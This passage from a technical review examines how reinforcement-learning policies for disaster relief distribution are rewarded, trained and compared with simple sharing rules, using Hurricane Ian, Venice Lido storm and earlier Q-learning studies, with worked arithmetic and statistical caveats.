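Here $q_{\min}$ is the lowest service ratio in the network. E is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each centre's ratio and the mean ratio. Q is the share of the network's total demand that the centres meet, and the last term is a penalty that applies only when Q is below 60%.

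If three centres each have a demand of 100 units, an uneven plan might give them service ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The mean ratio is 0.667, and the distances from it are 0.233, 0.233 and 0.467, so E, the average distance, is 0.311. An even plan that gives every centre a ratio of 0.5 has an E of 0.

| | Uneven plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|
| Units delivered | 200 | 150 |
| 2 × lowest service ratio | 0.40 | 1.00 |
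| −3 × mean absolute deviation | −0.93 | 0 |
| −4 × shortfall below 0.6 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Reward | −0.53 | 0.60 |

The even plan scores far higher, although it delivers a quarter less. At FEMA's default of three litres per person a day, the uneven plan gives people in two districts 2.7 litres each and people in the third 0.6 litres, while the even plan gives everyone 1.5 litres.

This may be what the designers want. Chowdhury and colleagues state that they put the worst-served centre and smaller disparities ahead of total service. In their simulated Hurricane Ian case, the trained policy raised the lowest service ratio but met less of the total demand than the simple rules did. That priority is reasonable, because people on 0.6 litres a day are in danger much sooner than people on 1.5, and a district that comes last every day has reason to distrust the whole operation. A planner who considers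 deprivation cost would often make the same choice.

The weights may also have effects that the designers did not intend. The penalty for service below 60% is meant to stop the network from achieving equality by serving every centre badly, but it is too weak to do so reliably. A plan that serves all three centres at 0.32 scores −0.48, which still beats the uneven plan, even though it delivers only 96 units instead of 200. Chowdhury and colleagues require the third weight to be at least as large as the second, and the second at least as large as the first. They list the values 2, 3 and 4 among the simulator settings without justifying them.

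A second problem appears when one centre can hand out more without taking anything from the others. If the first centre in the even plan distributes another 40 units from its own stock, the ratios become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Nobody is worse off, but the score falls from 0.60 to 0.47 because the gap has widened. Ideally the policy would send the 40 units to the other centres, but transfers take days and each centre has a daily limit on what it can ship. When shipping isn't possible, the policy can score higher that day by keeping food in the warehouse, which philosophers call levelling down.

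The lowest ratio and the gap also count each centre once, whatever its size. In the synthetic network, the smallest centre serves an area of 36,010 people and the largest an area of 211,890. The reward also doesn't depend on how long a centre has gone without supplies. The daily scores are the same whether one centre receives nothing for three days or three centres of equal size each receive nothing for one day in turn. The deprivation curve of van Steenbergen and colleagues assigns 106.8 to one resident's three-day wait, but a total of 11.3 to three residents' one-day waits.

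Designers can catch many of these problems before training by writing down a few dozen pairs of plans, asking the agency's logistics staff which plan in each pair they would choose, and checking whether the formula ranks them the same way. The arithmetic takes an afternoon, while fixing a fault found after training means retraining the policy.

### Needs and risks outside the formula

None of these rewards has a term for crew safety. They penalise a trip on a road that is about to flood only for its distance and perhaps its delay. A fixed limit on the risk to drivers, set outside the reward, is safer than a penalty within it, because a large enough shortage could outweigh the penalty. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that managers also set such a limit on how far a donor centre's own service may fall.

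CoRe-MARL measures supplies in pounds, so delivering a pound of insulin receives the same reward as delivering a pound of tinned beans. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras report that about 60% of the goods that arrive in a disaster area are not priority supplies and should never have been sent. A reward based on pounds would reward delivering them just as much as priority supplies. Their own model handles several kinds of supplies with separate needs, but it treats all people as identical, so a baby and a healthy adult have the same deprivation curve.

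The count omits people who never register. Chowdhury and colleagues used applications for federal assistance to scale needs in the Hurricane Ian case, so a county where many residents did not apply looks less badly hit than it was. Suppose 100 people in a district have registered, 150 need water, and the truck brings 90 rations. The recorded service ratio is 0.9, but the true ratio is 0.6. Once all the registered residents have water, rations for the other 50 people add nothing to the reward, and taking them from another centre that is short lowers it.

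## How the policy is trained

A policy starts as a neural network with random parameters (the adjustable numbers in its formula), so its first decisions are guesses. The training algorithm then adjusts those parameters using the results of simulated emergencies. Relief researchers have mainly used four families of algorithm, and the choice between them depends largely on the form of the decisions the policy must make.

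### Inputs and outputs

The policy's input is a list of numbers. For Quay, Market and Cape, the three districts in the earlier example, it could hold each district's stock and population, the hours since its last delivery, the water level on each road and the truck's position. The time since the last delivery is included because deprivation cost depends on how long people have waited. The list should also include earlier water levels, because a road under 20 cm of water may soon become impassable if the water is rising, but may soon clear if it is falling.

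Designers can add the last few readings to the policy's inputs or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode from one decision to the next. Chowdhury and colleagues chose a recurrent network for CoRe-MARL because the relief centres have to infer the hidden course of the disruption from their observations so far. Designers also normally rescale the inputs. Otherwise, a population of 5,000 would have far more influence than a water level of 0.2 metres early in training.

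A standard network has a fixed number of inputs, so one trained for ten distribution points has no inputs for an eleventh that opens during the emergency. Some designs avoid this by applying the same small calculation to every site and then combining the results.

The output can be an allocation of supplies, an assignment of vehicles or a route. Even a simple allocation offers a surprising number of options. van Steenbergen and colleagues describe the test case in *DHL*, the 2022 study by Fan and colleagues, as having ten districts and three units of supplies per period. If the units are identical and all of them must go out, one district can receive all three (10 ways), one can receive two and another one (90 ways), or three districts can receive one each (120 ways). That makes 220 possible allocations. In general, the number of ways to divide n units among k districts is

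$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}$$

With 30 units instead of three, the ten districts have about 212 million possible allocations, before anyone has chosen a vehicle or a road.

For a small problem, designers can number every complete allocation from 1 to 220 and have the network choose a number. Some allocations may be impossible at a given moment, such as those that send out more than the hub holds. Milani and colleagues, who extended Fan and colleagues' problem, use an action mask to remove these allocations before the policy chooses.

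For larger problems, the policy divides each centre's stock into shares. In CoRe-MARL, each of the six centres outputs seven shares, for local service, the reserve and the five other centres. The shares always add up to one, so a centre can't allocate more than it has. For example, if a centre has 10,000 pounds of food and the local share is 0.6, 6,000 pounds are available for local service. If local demand is only 5,000 pounds, the simulator caps local service at that amount and the other 1,000 pounds stay in stock.

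Shares work better for pounds of food than for trucks, which can't be divided. A common formula for producing shares, the softmax, raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw outputs of 1, 0 and 0 become shares of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. For an agency with three trucks, these shares come to 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64 trucks, which round to 2, 1 and 1, one more truck than the agency has. Designers therefore need a rule for turning shares into whole vehicles, and they have to train the policy with that rule in place.

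A network can build a route one stop at a time. With ten stops to visit, it scores all ten, picks one, scores the remaining nine, and so on. That takes 55 scores, although the stops can be visited in about 3.6 million orders. Pointer networks work this way, and Pu and colleagues report several uses of them on search-and-rescue routing problems. The network cannot change an earlier choice. If the first stop was a mistake, it can only order the remaining stops as well as possible, unless the program generates many routes and keeps the best one.

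| Family | What the network produces | Example in relief distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | A score for every decision on a list | Fan and colleagues |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient | One set of amounts or shares | Wang, Chen and Wang |
| Approximate value function | An estimate of the costs still to come | van Steenbergen and colleagues |
| Proximal policy optimisation | Probabilities for the possible decisions | Chowdhury and colleagues |

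### Deep Q-networks

A Q-value is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. Q-learning improves its estimate of each Q-value after every decision:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The latter is the reward received plus the best estimate for what follows.

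In the example with one truck, Hill and Harbour, serving Harbour in the morning is worth 4, and serving Hill in the afternoon is worth another 6. Every estimate starts at zero, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting. After the first run, the estimate for Harbour in the morning is 2, halfway from 0 to the reward of 4, and the estimate for Hill in the afternoon is 3. On the second run, the morning target is 4 + 3 = 7, so the morning estimate rises to 4.5. It reaches 6.5 on the third run and approaches 10 as the runs continue. The afternoon reward affects the morning estimate only through the afternoon estimate, so long episodes with late consequences take longer to learn.

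Yu and colleagues used Q-learning to allocate relief in 2021, and Fan and colleagues followed with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the squared gap:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The program runs an episode, usually taking the action with the highest score but sometimes a random one, so that it also tries actions whose scores are too low. It stores every decision and its result in a memory, then draws a random batch from the memory and adjusts θ. Consecutive hours of one storm are very similar, so drawing at random keeps the network from overfitting to the most recent storm. The target is computed with θ⁻, an older copy of the parameters that the program updates only occasionally, so that each adjustment to θ doesn't also move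 the target.

The maximum in the formula biases the estimates upward. If all 220 allocations are really worth 10, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be around 12.8. The program uses this as the value of the next state and passes the error back to earlier decisions. Longer action lists increase the bias and also require more outputs.

According to Pu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues' network outperformed heuristics and exact algorithms, especially on large and changing problems. An exact algorithm that has time to finish finds the best possible solution for its objective, given the information it has. With the same information, the network's advantage over exact methods must therefore be in speed, or on problems too large for them to finish.

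### Deep deterministic policy gradient and Typhoon Mangkhut

A deep Q-network cannot list every possible set of shares, because there are infinitely many. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses two networks instead. The actor, μ, takes in the state and outputs one action, such as a set of shares. The critic, Q, takes in the state and the action and estimates the total reward. The critic learns much as a deep Q-network does, except that the actor's own choice takes the place of the maximum:

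$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi^-}\!\left(s',\, \mu_{\theta^-}(s')\right)$$

The program moves the critic's estimate towards the target y. It then adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

The first factor measures how the estimate changes with the action, and the second measures how the action changes with the actor's parameters θ. Suppose the actor gives Market half the water. The critic estimates that one more percentage point for Cape would add 0.05 to the total reward, and that one point less for Market would reduce it by 0.02. The update then shifts a little water from Market to Cape. During training, the program adds random noise to the actions to test how other divisions of the water affect the reward.

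Training adjusts the actor in whichever direction the critic estimates will increase value, even when that estimate is wrong. If the critic overrates an extreme allocation that has rarely been tried in simulation, the actor moves towards it, and the mistake persists until enough simulated failures correct the critic. DDPG is known to be sensitive to its settings for this reason.

In an early storm-surge case, Wang, Chen and Wang (*IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, 2023) used DDPG to train a policy that allocates rescue resources during the surge from Typhoon Mangkhut. According to a two-sentence summary by Pu and colleagues, the policy produces near-optimal plans in much less time. The summary does not give the state, the reward, the number of districts, the baselines or the computing times.

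Without those details, the result is hard to judge. DDPG outputs continuous numbers, so the decisions were presumably amounts or shares, perhaps with a rounding step. To show that a policy is near-optimal, researchers need the optimum or a good bound on it, which suggests that a solver could handle at least some of the test cases. An agency has the least need for a trained policy in those cases. The time saved could still matter, but only if the solver was too slow for the pace of decisions.

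Later studies added individual roads (Daya Bay), measured water levels (the Lido) and separate relief centres with delayed shipments (CoRe-MARL). For Daya Bay, Liu and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which suits a choice among eight directions. None of the three policies routes supply trucks over flooding roads, so the closest precedent is still the Mangkhut study, which was done in simulation.

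### Approximate value functions, trucks and drones

The third family leaves the choice of action to an optimiser and trains a network, or a simpler formula, only to estimate what the choice will cost later. van Steenbergen and colleagues use this approach to divide scarce supplies among districts over several periods, with uncertain supply and demand. Because their objective is a cost, lower values are better. In its usual form, the method has two steps:

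$$\hat v_t = \min_{a}\left[\, C(s_t,a) + \bar V(s_t^{a}) \,\right]$$

$$\bar V(s_{t-1}^{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar V(s_{t-1}^{a}) + \alpha\, \hat v_t$$

C is the immediate cost of action a, and $s_t^a$ is the situation just after the decision, before any new demand or supply becomes known. $\bar V$ is the estimated cost from that point on. In the first step, the optimiser finds the action with the lowest sum of these two costs. In the second, the program uses that sum to correct the estimate it made one period earlier.

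Suppose a trip to Cape costs 40 and the estimated future cost afterwards is 300, while a trip to Market costs 20 and leaves an estimated 350. The optimiser chooses Cape because its total is 340, compared with 370 for Market. New reports then arrive, and the best plan in the next period has a total cost of 400. With α at 0.1, the estimate of 300 rises by a tenth of the difference, to 310. Over many simulated emergencies, the estimates come to include the average cost of unfavourable reports.

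This method can handle millions of allocations because no network has to list them. van Steenbergen and colleagues compared two forms of $\bar V$. One is a sum of linear formulas, one for each district, which an optimiser can search quickly. The other is a neural network, which can represent nonlinear effects, such as a deprivation cost that rises faster with every hour. The neural network gave the best results, while the linear version performed slightly worse but scaled better to large problems.

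The learned methods improved on the best alternative by 6–8%. The alternatives included proximal policy optimisation and re-optimisation with a solver, which needs no training. However, re-optimisation beat the learned methods in tests where the fleet had trucks but no drones.

The drones themselves made a larger difference in simulation. The journal version reports that they cut combined costs by 16–20% and the longest waits by 19–40%. The 19% is for the Nepal case, where the preprint's results show the longest wait falling from 32 hours to 26. (The accompanying text has 36 hours, apparently a slip.) These percentages compare one fleet with another, so they measure the benefit of the drones. The 6–8% is the better guide to the benefit of learning.

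A companion study used trucks and drones for deliveries with uncertain travel times. The data set, described in *Instances of "Reinforcement learning for humanitarian relief distribution with trucks and UAVs"* (van Steenbergen, 2023), includes the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, with 84 delivery locations and six vehicles, and the 2018 tsunami in Indonesia, with 343 locations and 16 vehicles. The operation lasts eight hours, and each location needs between one and five units within a time window. The locations are real, but the researchers drew the demands and time windows at random because detailed records did not exist.

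A truck carries ten units at about 30 km/h, and a drone carries one unit at 120 km/h in a straight line. Replacing three of the six Nepal trucks with drones cuts what the fleet can carry at one time from 60 units to 33. Ignoring loading time, a drone delivers more than a truck over the same period only if the road is more than two and a half times as long as the straight line. For a village 20 km away in a straight line and 40 km away by road, the truck's round trip takes 160 minutes. A drone can make eight trips in that time, delivering eight units to the truck's ten. If the road is 60 km long, the drone can make twelve trips during the truck's round trip and deliver twelve units.

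That arithmetic fits the finding in the University of Twente's *Drones accelerate and improve humanitarian aid delivery during disasters* that drones help most with the 10 to 20% of locations that are hardest to reach. Pu and colleagues likewise report that the companion study found the largest gains in remote places and those with low demand. The same should hold after a surge, when a flooded causeway can turn a short drive into a long detour. But the simulated drones fly at a constant speed whatever the wind, which is optimistic for the day after a typhoon. There is also little practical experience to draw on. Van Steenbergen's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and coordination of UAVs in humanitarian logistics* (2024), describes cargo drones as not yet deployed for relief deliveries, although the World Food Programme's flights in Nepal are an exception.

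### Proximal policy optimisation and the central critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each decision, or a distribution over possible shares, and the program draws a decision from it. A critic estimates the total reward to expect from each state. The difference between the actual total and the critic's estimate is the advantage, A. Training makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits how much each round of updates can gain by changing the policy:

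$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio ρ is the decision's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2.

In the two-district example, suppose the policy begins by choosing Hill or Harbour with equal probability in the morning and already makes the best choice in the afternoon. Starting with Harbour always yields 10 and starting with Hill yields 6.8 on average, so a well-trained critic estimates the morning's value at 8.4. A run that starts with Harbour has an advantage of +1.6, so the program raises Harbour's probability. Once the probability reaches 0.6, which is 1.2 times the old value, raising it further adds nothing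 to L. The program then runs new episodes under the updated policy and repeats the process.

The limit matters because a single run can push the policy towards the worse choice. In one run out of five, the road to Harbour stays open all day, and a truck that went to Hill first also earns 10. That run has an advantage of +1.6 too, so it makes the policy more likely to send the truck to Hill first. The limit keeps this step small, so the next batch of runs can easily reverse it.

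PPO makes a few passes over each batch of experience and then discards it, because its update formula relies on recent decisions made by nearly the same policy. Deep Q-networks and DDPG can reuse old experience from memory, so PPO tends to need more simulated episodes than they do. This is practical when the simulator is fast. CoRe-MARL's 30,000 training episodes contain 3.6 million decisions by individual centres.

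Chowdhury and colleagues use the multi-agent form of PPO. Each centre's policy receives only that centre's observations, but during training a central critic receives the records of all six centres. After training, the program discards the critic, and each centre can run its policy on its own observations.

The central critic helps with decisions whose benefits appear at other centres. If one centre sends 1,000 pounds of food to another on Monday and it arrives on Wednesday, the sender's own records show a loss of stock on Monday and a better network reward on Wednesday, with nothing to connect them. A critic limited to those records cannot predict the improvement, so the unexpected reward raises the advantage of whatever the sender did on Wednesday. A critic with every centre's records can take into account that the other centre was short on Monday and that its stock recovered on Wednesday.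 Its estimates are more accurate, which leaves less noise in the advantages.

To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues also trained independent PPO, a version in which the centres learn without the central critic. In simulation, the version with the central critic did better on average, both for the whole network and for the worst-served centre. Credit can still be misassigned, because all the centres share one reward. If one centre makes a well-judged transfer on the same day that another keeps food it doesn't need, a good result makes both decisions more likely. Thousands of episodes in which the two decisions don't coincide can separate their effects, but a network with sixty centres would need far more of those episodes than a network with six.

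## How trained policies compare with simple rules

An agency can write a simple rule in one sentence and use it the same day. A trained policy needs a simulator, long training and staff who can check its decisions, so it has to perform clearly better to justify the extra work. Two 2026 studies compared trained policies with simple rules in simulations that used records of real storms. In one, the trained policy did more for the worst-served place but delivered less overall. In the other, it did about as well as a rule that deploys sandbags once.

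### Hurricane Ian in six counties

Chowdhury and colleagues trained CoRe-MARL's six relief centres on invented disruptions, then tested them without retraining in a simulation of Hurricane Ian. The simulation covers six counties in southwest Florida for 20 days, starting two days before landfall on 28 September 2022. The daily share of customers without electricity, which drives the simulated disruption, peaked at 84% in Charlotte County and 49% in Manatee County. The disruption in each county followed a course that had not appeared in training.

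The researchers compared the learned policy with three rules and with independent PPO, the version trained without a central critic. Under "no sharing", each centre serves its own residents and ships nothing. Under "equal sharing", each centre serves its residents first and ships any surplus in equal parts to the other five, up to a daily limit. "Need-based sharing" divides the same surplus in proportion to the other centres' shortfalls on the previous day.

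| Method | Worst-centre service | Share of total demand met | Service gap | Shipped between centres (share of demand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.276 | 0.726 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Equal sharing | 0.419 | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.127 |
| Need-based sharing | 0.353 | 0.746 | 0.203 | 0.108 |
| Independent PPO | 0.358 | 0.630 | 0.145 | 0.222 |
| Learned policy with central critic | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.126 | 0.218 |

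Worst-centre service is the lowest service ratio in the network each day, averaged over the 20 days. The lowest ratio can come from a different county each day. The learned policy scores highest on this measure. Equal sharing, which needs no training, achieves four-fifths of the learned policy's improvement over no sharing and also raises total service.

For every 1,000 pounds of food that residents need, the learned policy hands out 686, less than equal sharing (749) or no sharing (726). The sharing rules ship only what is left after a centre has met the day's local demand, while the learned policy can ship food that local residents need that day. It also ships far more, and each shipment spends one to four days on the road. The reward gives no direct credit for total service above 60%, so it provided little incentive to close the gap during training.

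Charlotte, the hardest-hit county, gained the most. Its service over the 20 days rose from 0.348 without sharing to 0.551 under the learned policy, which sent it a net inflow equal to 31% of its demand. Much of this gain came from reducing service in Lee County, where it fell from 0.918 to 0.766. The sharing rules also lowered Lee's service, to 0.860, because food a county ships today is unavailable if its own demand exceeds supply tomorrow. DeSoto, which had the second-highest rate of applications for federal assistance, did better under equal sharing (0.690) than under the learned policy (0.616).

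Lee County is an odd donor because Hurricane Ian came ashore there. It has spare food only because the simulation takes its supply data from a food bank and uses the network's surplus centre to represent Lee. The county figures show how the policy handles a surplus, but they are a poor guide to how it would have treated Lee in 2022.

The comparison also favours the learned policy because training adjusted it to the reward over 30,000 episodes, while nobody adjusted the rules. None of the rules can hold back local supplies to help a neighbour that is worse off, which is what the learned policy does differently. A rule such as "meet at most 80% of local demand while any other centre is below 50%, and ship the rest there" could do the same. Each centre already receives the previous day's service ratios, so this rule would need no new information, and the researchers could have tuned the two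 percentages on the training scenarios. Until someone tests such a rule, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from being allowed to hold back local supplies.

Small changes to a baseline can greatly affect a comparison. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained networks to find a ball in a small grid world. A network with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points, but a memory-free network of the same size that also received the time step as input came within 3.3 points of the network with memory on new maps.

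### Eighteen storm windows on the Lido

Sano and colleagues gave their rule much more attention. Venice's emergency plan for the Lido has two mandatory actions, an alert when the forecast exceeds 110 cm and an evacuation at 150 cm, which the simulator triggers automatically. Five more, including sandbags and assisted evacuation, depend on the duty officer's judgement. The learned policy and the rule differ only in how they use those five.

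The team cut the tide-gauge record into 24-hour windows around storms. It used 16 windows to tune the rule and 18 to test every method, and excluded the storms in either set from training. Each candidate rule was to take a given action, up to a set number of times, when the highest water level forecast for the next few hours reached a threshold. The best of the 300 candidates on the tuning windows was to deploy sandbags once, when the 12-hour forecast reached 120 cm. The team then trained the policy five times from different random starting points, for 500,000 steps each.

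The main measure is exposure in person-hours, which counts the people in flooded zones each hour and adds up the hours. If 100 people spend three hours in a flooded zone, that makes 300. These are the results with perfect forecasts:

| Method | Exposure per window (person-hours) | Most people exposed at once (average) | Windows with no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory actions only | 2,424 | 805 | 7 of 18 |
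| Plan's own triggers added | 1,439 | 722 | 7 of 18 |
| Tuned rule | 308 | 233 | 13 of 18 |
| Learned policy (5 training runs) | 262 ± 26 | 187 | About 14 of 18 |

Before seeing any results, Sano and colleagues decided that the learned policy would count as better than the rule only if its exposure was lower by more than the 95% bootstrap interval in most of the training runs. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing test cases at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average difference thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of those averages. Without a criterion fixed in advance, the team could have reported only a 15% cut in exposure or a 20% cut in the peak. The difference ranged from 172 person-hours in the policy's favour to 34 in the rule's, and none of the five runs met the criterion.

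The result is a tie, but most of the windows gave the two methods no chance to differ. Outcomes were identical on 16 of the 18 windows, so the entire average difference comes from two storms. If the bootstrap resamples whole windows, as is usual, about 12% of its samples contain neither storm and show no difference. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it would have included zero however well the policy did in those two storms. For the interval to exclude zero, the policy would have had to do better in at least four storms.

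A second test added forecast errors and allowed at most two sandbag deployments. The team tuned a new rule for these conditions, and it did slightly better than the learned policy, with 645 person-hours against 673 ± 38. As in the first test, no training run passed.

Sano and colleagues attribute the tie to the simulated territory. Under both methods, the simulator sends sandbags to the zone with the deepest forecast flooding, and a single zone carries 90% of the exposure. Each storm therefore has only one good action, which both methods find. The policy found it without being given a threshold, a respectable result for the training method, but an agency that already has the rule gains little from the policy.

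### Greedy rules in an earlier study

Simple rules had also done well in earlier work. In 2023, Milani and colleagues compared their masked Q-learning policy with two greedy rules. The one-step rule checks every possible allocation and picks the one with the best immediate result, while the two-step rule also takes the next period into account. One hub served three to five locations over six periods, and the researchers tested each method on 100 episodes. The percentages below show how each method's result differed from that of the two-step rule, with positive values meaning a worse result.

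| Locations | Hub capacity | One-step rule | Q-learning | Time, one-step rule | Time, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | +8.5% | −5.0% | 0.5 s | 548 s |
| 4 | 8 | +2.7% | +28.5% | 44 s | 3,584 s |
| 5 | 6 | +7.4% | +33.4% | 276 s | 7,169 s |

Q-learning beat both the one-step and two-step rules only in the two smallest cases. With more locations, its table had so many entries that training visited many of them too rarely. Milani and colleagues concluded that the one-step rule gave the best balance of quality and time. A deep Q-network, which they tried only on the smallest problems, gave a result 600% worse than the two-step rule's after four hours of training.

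The running times are not directly comparable, because Q-learning is trained before the emergency and the greedy rules calculate their decisions during it. With five locations, the two-step rule took 62,827 seconds. If that covers all 100 episodes of six periods, each decision took about 105 seconds, which is fast enough for a dispatcher who decides every few hours. The one-step rule needed less than half a second. Demand in this test was fixed and known, which suits a rule that calculates ahead, and the researchers suggest that learning might do better when demand is random.

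### Variation between training runs

Training the same policy twice, with identical settings but different random numbers, produces two different networks. In a third test in the Lido study, Sano and colleagues switched off the part of the network that passes information between neighbouring zones, roads and shelters. Average exposure rose only slightly, from 262 to 285 person-hours, but the standard deviation across the five runs tripled, from 26 to 77. A run one standard deviation worse than average would have an exposure of 362, well above the rule's 308. An agency installs only one network, which may perform much worse than the average of the five. It can train several and keep the one that does best on the tuning storms, provided that it then tests that network on storms it didn't use to choose it.

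| Study | Training runs | Test cases | What the ± figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido di Venezia (Sano and colleagues) | 5 | 18 storm windows | Spread between training runs |
| CoRe-MARL (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Not stated | 20 synthetic disruptions; 20 versions of Ian | Spread between test cases |
| Q-learning (Milani and colleagues) | Not stated | 100 episodes per problem | No ± figures given |

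Applied papers often leave out the number of training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of 66 papers. It recommends at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Even five runs can give misleading results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games, in which adding random noise to a method appeared to help in about half the comparisons based on five runs per game. Using few runs can also make results look more consistent than they are. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, the uncertainty on two tasks was larger with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three happened to agree.

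How many runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. Reveron-Fonseca uses a standard formula, which for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ comes to

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where V is the variance of the difference from one training run to the next. In the Ian case, the learned policy leads equal sharing by 0.035 in worst-centre service. If training runs differed with a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure, since Chowdhury and colleagues give none), detecting a lead of that size would take about 10 runs. Detecting a lead half as large would take about 40.

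*What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, warns that only the spread between independent training runs counts in this calculation. The ± 0.065 that Chowdhury and colleagues report for worst-centre service in the Ian case is the spread between noisy versions of the storm, so it can't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good policy. The same doubt applies to the central critic's lead over independent PPO, which is much larger, at 0.096, but may come from only one trained system of each kind.

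### Twenty versions of one hurricane

The 20 versions of Ian have the same power cuts in the same counties on the same days, but differ in random fluctuations in demand, supply, travel times and losses. Demand at a centre, for instance, varies by about 9% from day to day around its expected level. Chowdhury and colleagues ran every method on the same 20 versions and found that the learned policy's lead in worst-centre service was statistically significant. The lead of these particular trained networks in this hurricane is therefore unlikely to be due to luck with the daily fluctuations.

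It reveals much less about the next hurricane. Reveron-Fonseca separates the uncertainty in a score into parts that come from the training run, the test map and the randomness of each trial. With storms in place of maps, and leaving out a term for training runs that suit some storms better than others, the variance of an average result is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{storm}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{R\,S\,K}$$

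for R training runs, S storms and K noisy versions of each storm. The Ian case has K = 20 but S = 1, so its 20 versions shrink only the last term.

In an invented example, the learned policy's lead varies with a standard deviation of 0.06 between storms, 0.03 between training runs and 0.04 between versions of the same storm. With one training run and 20 versions of one storm, the uncertainty in the lead is 0.068, about twice the measured lead. Running a thousand versions of that storm reduces the uncertainty only to 0.067. With five training runs and two versions of each of ten storms, it drops to 0.024.

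In Reveron-Fonseca's own experiment, 64 test maps were too few to estimate one network's score on new maps to within 5 points, however many training runs were added. The Lido results have the same problem. Five training runs with a spread of 26 person-hours are enough to put the method's average on those 18 windows within about 12 person-hours of 262, comfortably below the rule's 308. But most of the uncertainty is about other storms, and more training runs would not remove it.

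The synthetic tests of CoRe-MARL were more varied, with 20 disruptions that the policy had not seen. The learned policy's lead over equal sharing in worst-centre service was smaller in these tests (0.356 against 0.342) and not statistically significant. It also met less of the total demand than equal sharing did (0.628 against 0.698). All 20 disruptions came from the same five courses as the training set, so this was still a fairly easy test.

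### Averages and the worst outcomes

A good average can hide a few disastrous storms. One way to expose them is the mean of the worst 10% of outcomes, a version of what statisticians call conditional value at risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting such measures for safety-critical tasks. For a loss L, such as hours without water, the definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,L \mid L \ge q_{0.9}(L)\,\right]$$

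where $q_{0.9}$ is the level that separates the worst tenth of outcomes from the rest. With 20 storms, the calculation is simply the average of the two worst. Here is a made-up set, giving the longest wait for water in each of 20 storms, in hours:

| | Longest wait in each storm | Mean | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 46, 58 | 17.5 | (46 + 58) / 2 = 52 |
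| Simple rule | 16, 17, 17, 18, 18, 18, 19, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24, 26, 28 | 20.4 | (26 + 28) / 2 = 27 |

The trained policy does better than the simple rule in 18 storms and on average. But in the policy's two worst storms, someone waits about two days for relief, so an agency would have good reason to prefer the rule.

Neither 2026 study reports this measure. Worst-centre service in CoRe-MARL looks similar, but it is the service level at the worst-served centre each day, averaged over all days and test cases, so it can hide very poor results in a single storm.

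The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how each policy performs in the worst 10% of results for Ian. If results follow a bell curve, the mean of that 10% lies 1.755 standard deviations below the overall average. For worst-centre service, that gives 0.454 − 1.755 × 0.065 = 0.34 for the learned policy and 0.419 − 1.755 × 0.099 = 0.25 for equal sharing. The learned policy's lead grows from 0.035 on average to about 0.09 in the worst 10% because its results vary less between versions of the storm. This is the most encouraging result in the Ian case on bad outcomes, but it covers only bad versions of Ian.

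Measuring the worst outcomes properly takes many test storms. The worst tenth of the 18 Lido windows is fewer than two windows. To average over 20 storms in the worst tenth, researchers would need 200 test storms, most of which would have to be simulated.

### When training pays

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that learned coordination is most valuable when an emergency lasts a long time or gets worse, and that simple rules handle short emergencies well. Sano and colleagues attribute the tie between trained policies and simple rules in their study to the lack of any choice about where to act. Together, these findings suggest that training is worthwhile when responders must choose where to act, supplies are scarce and the emergency is prolonged, and that simple rules suffice otherwise.

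CoRe-MARL's synthetic tests give some support to the part about prolonged emergencies. The table shows worst-centre service for the five courses that a disruption could follow:

| Course of the disruption | Equal sharing | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Early recovery | 0.473 | 0.435 |
| Delayed peak | 0.328 | 0.362 |
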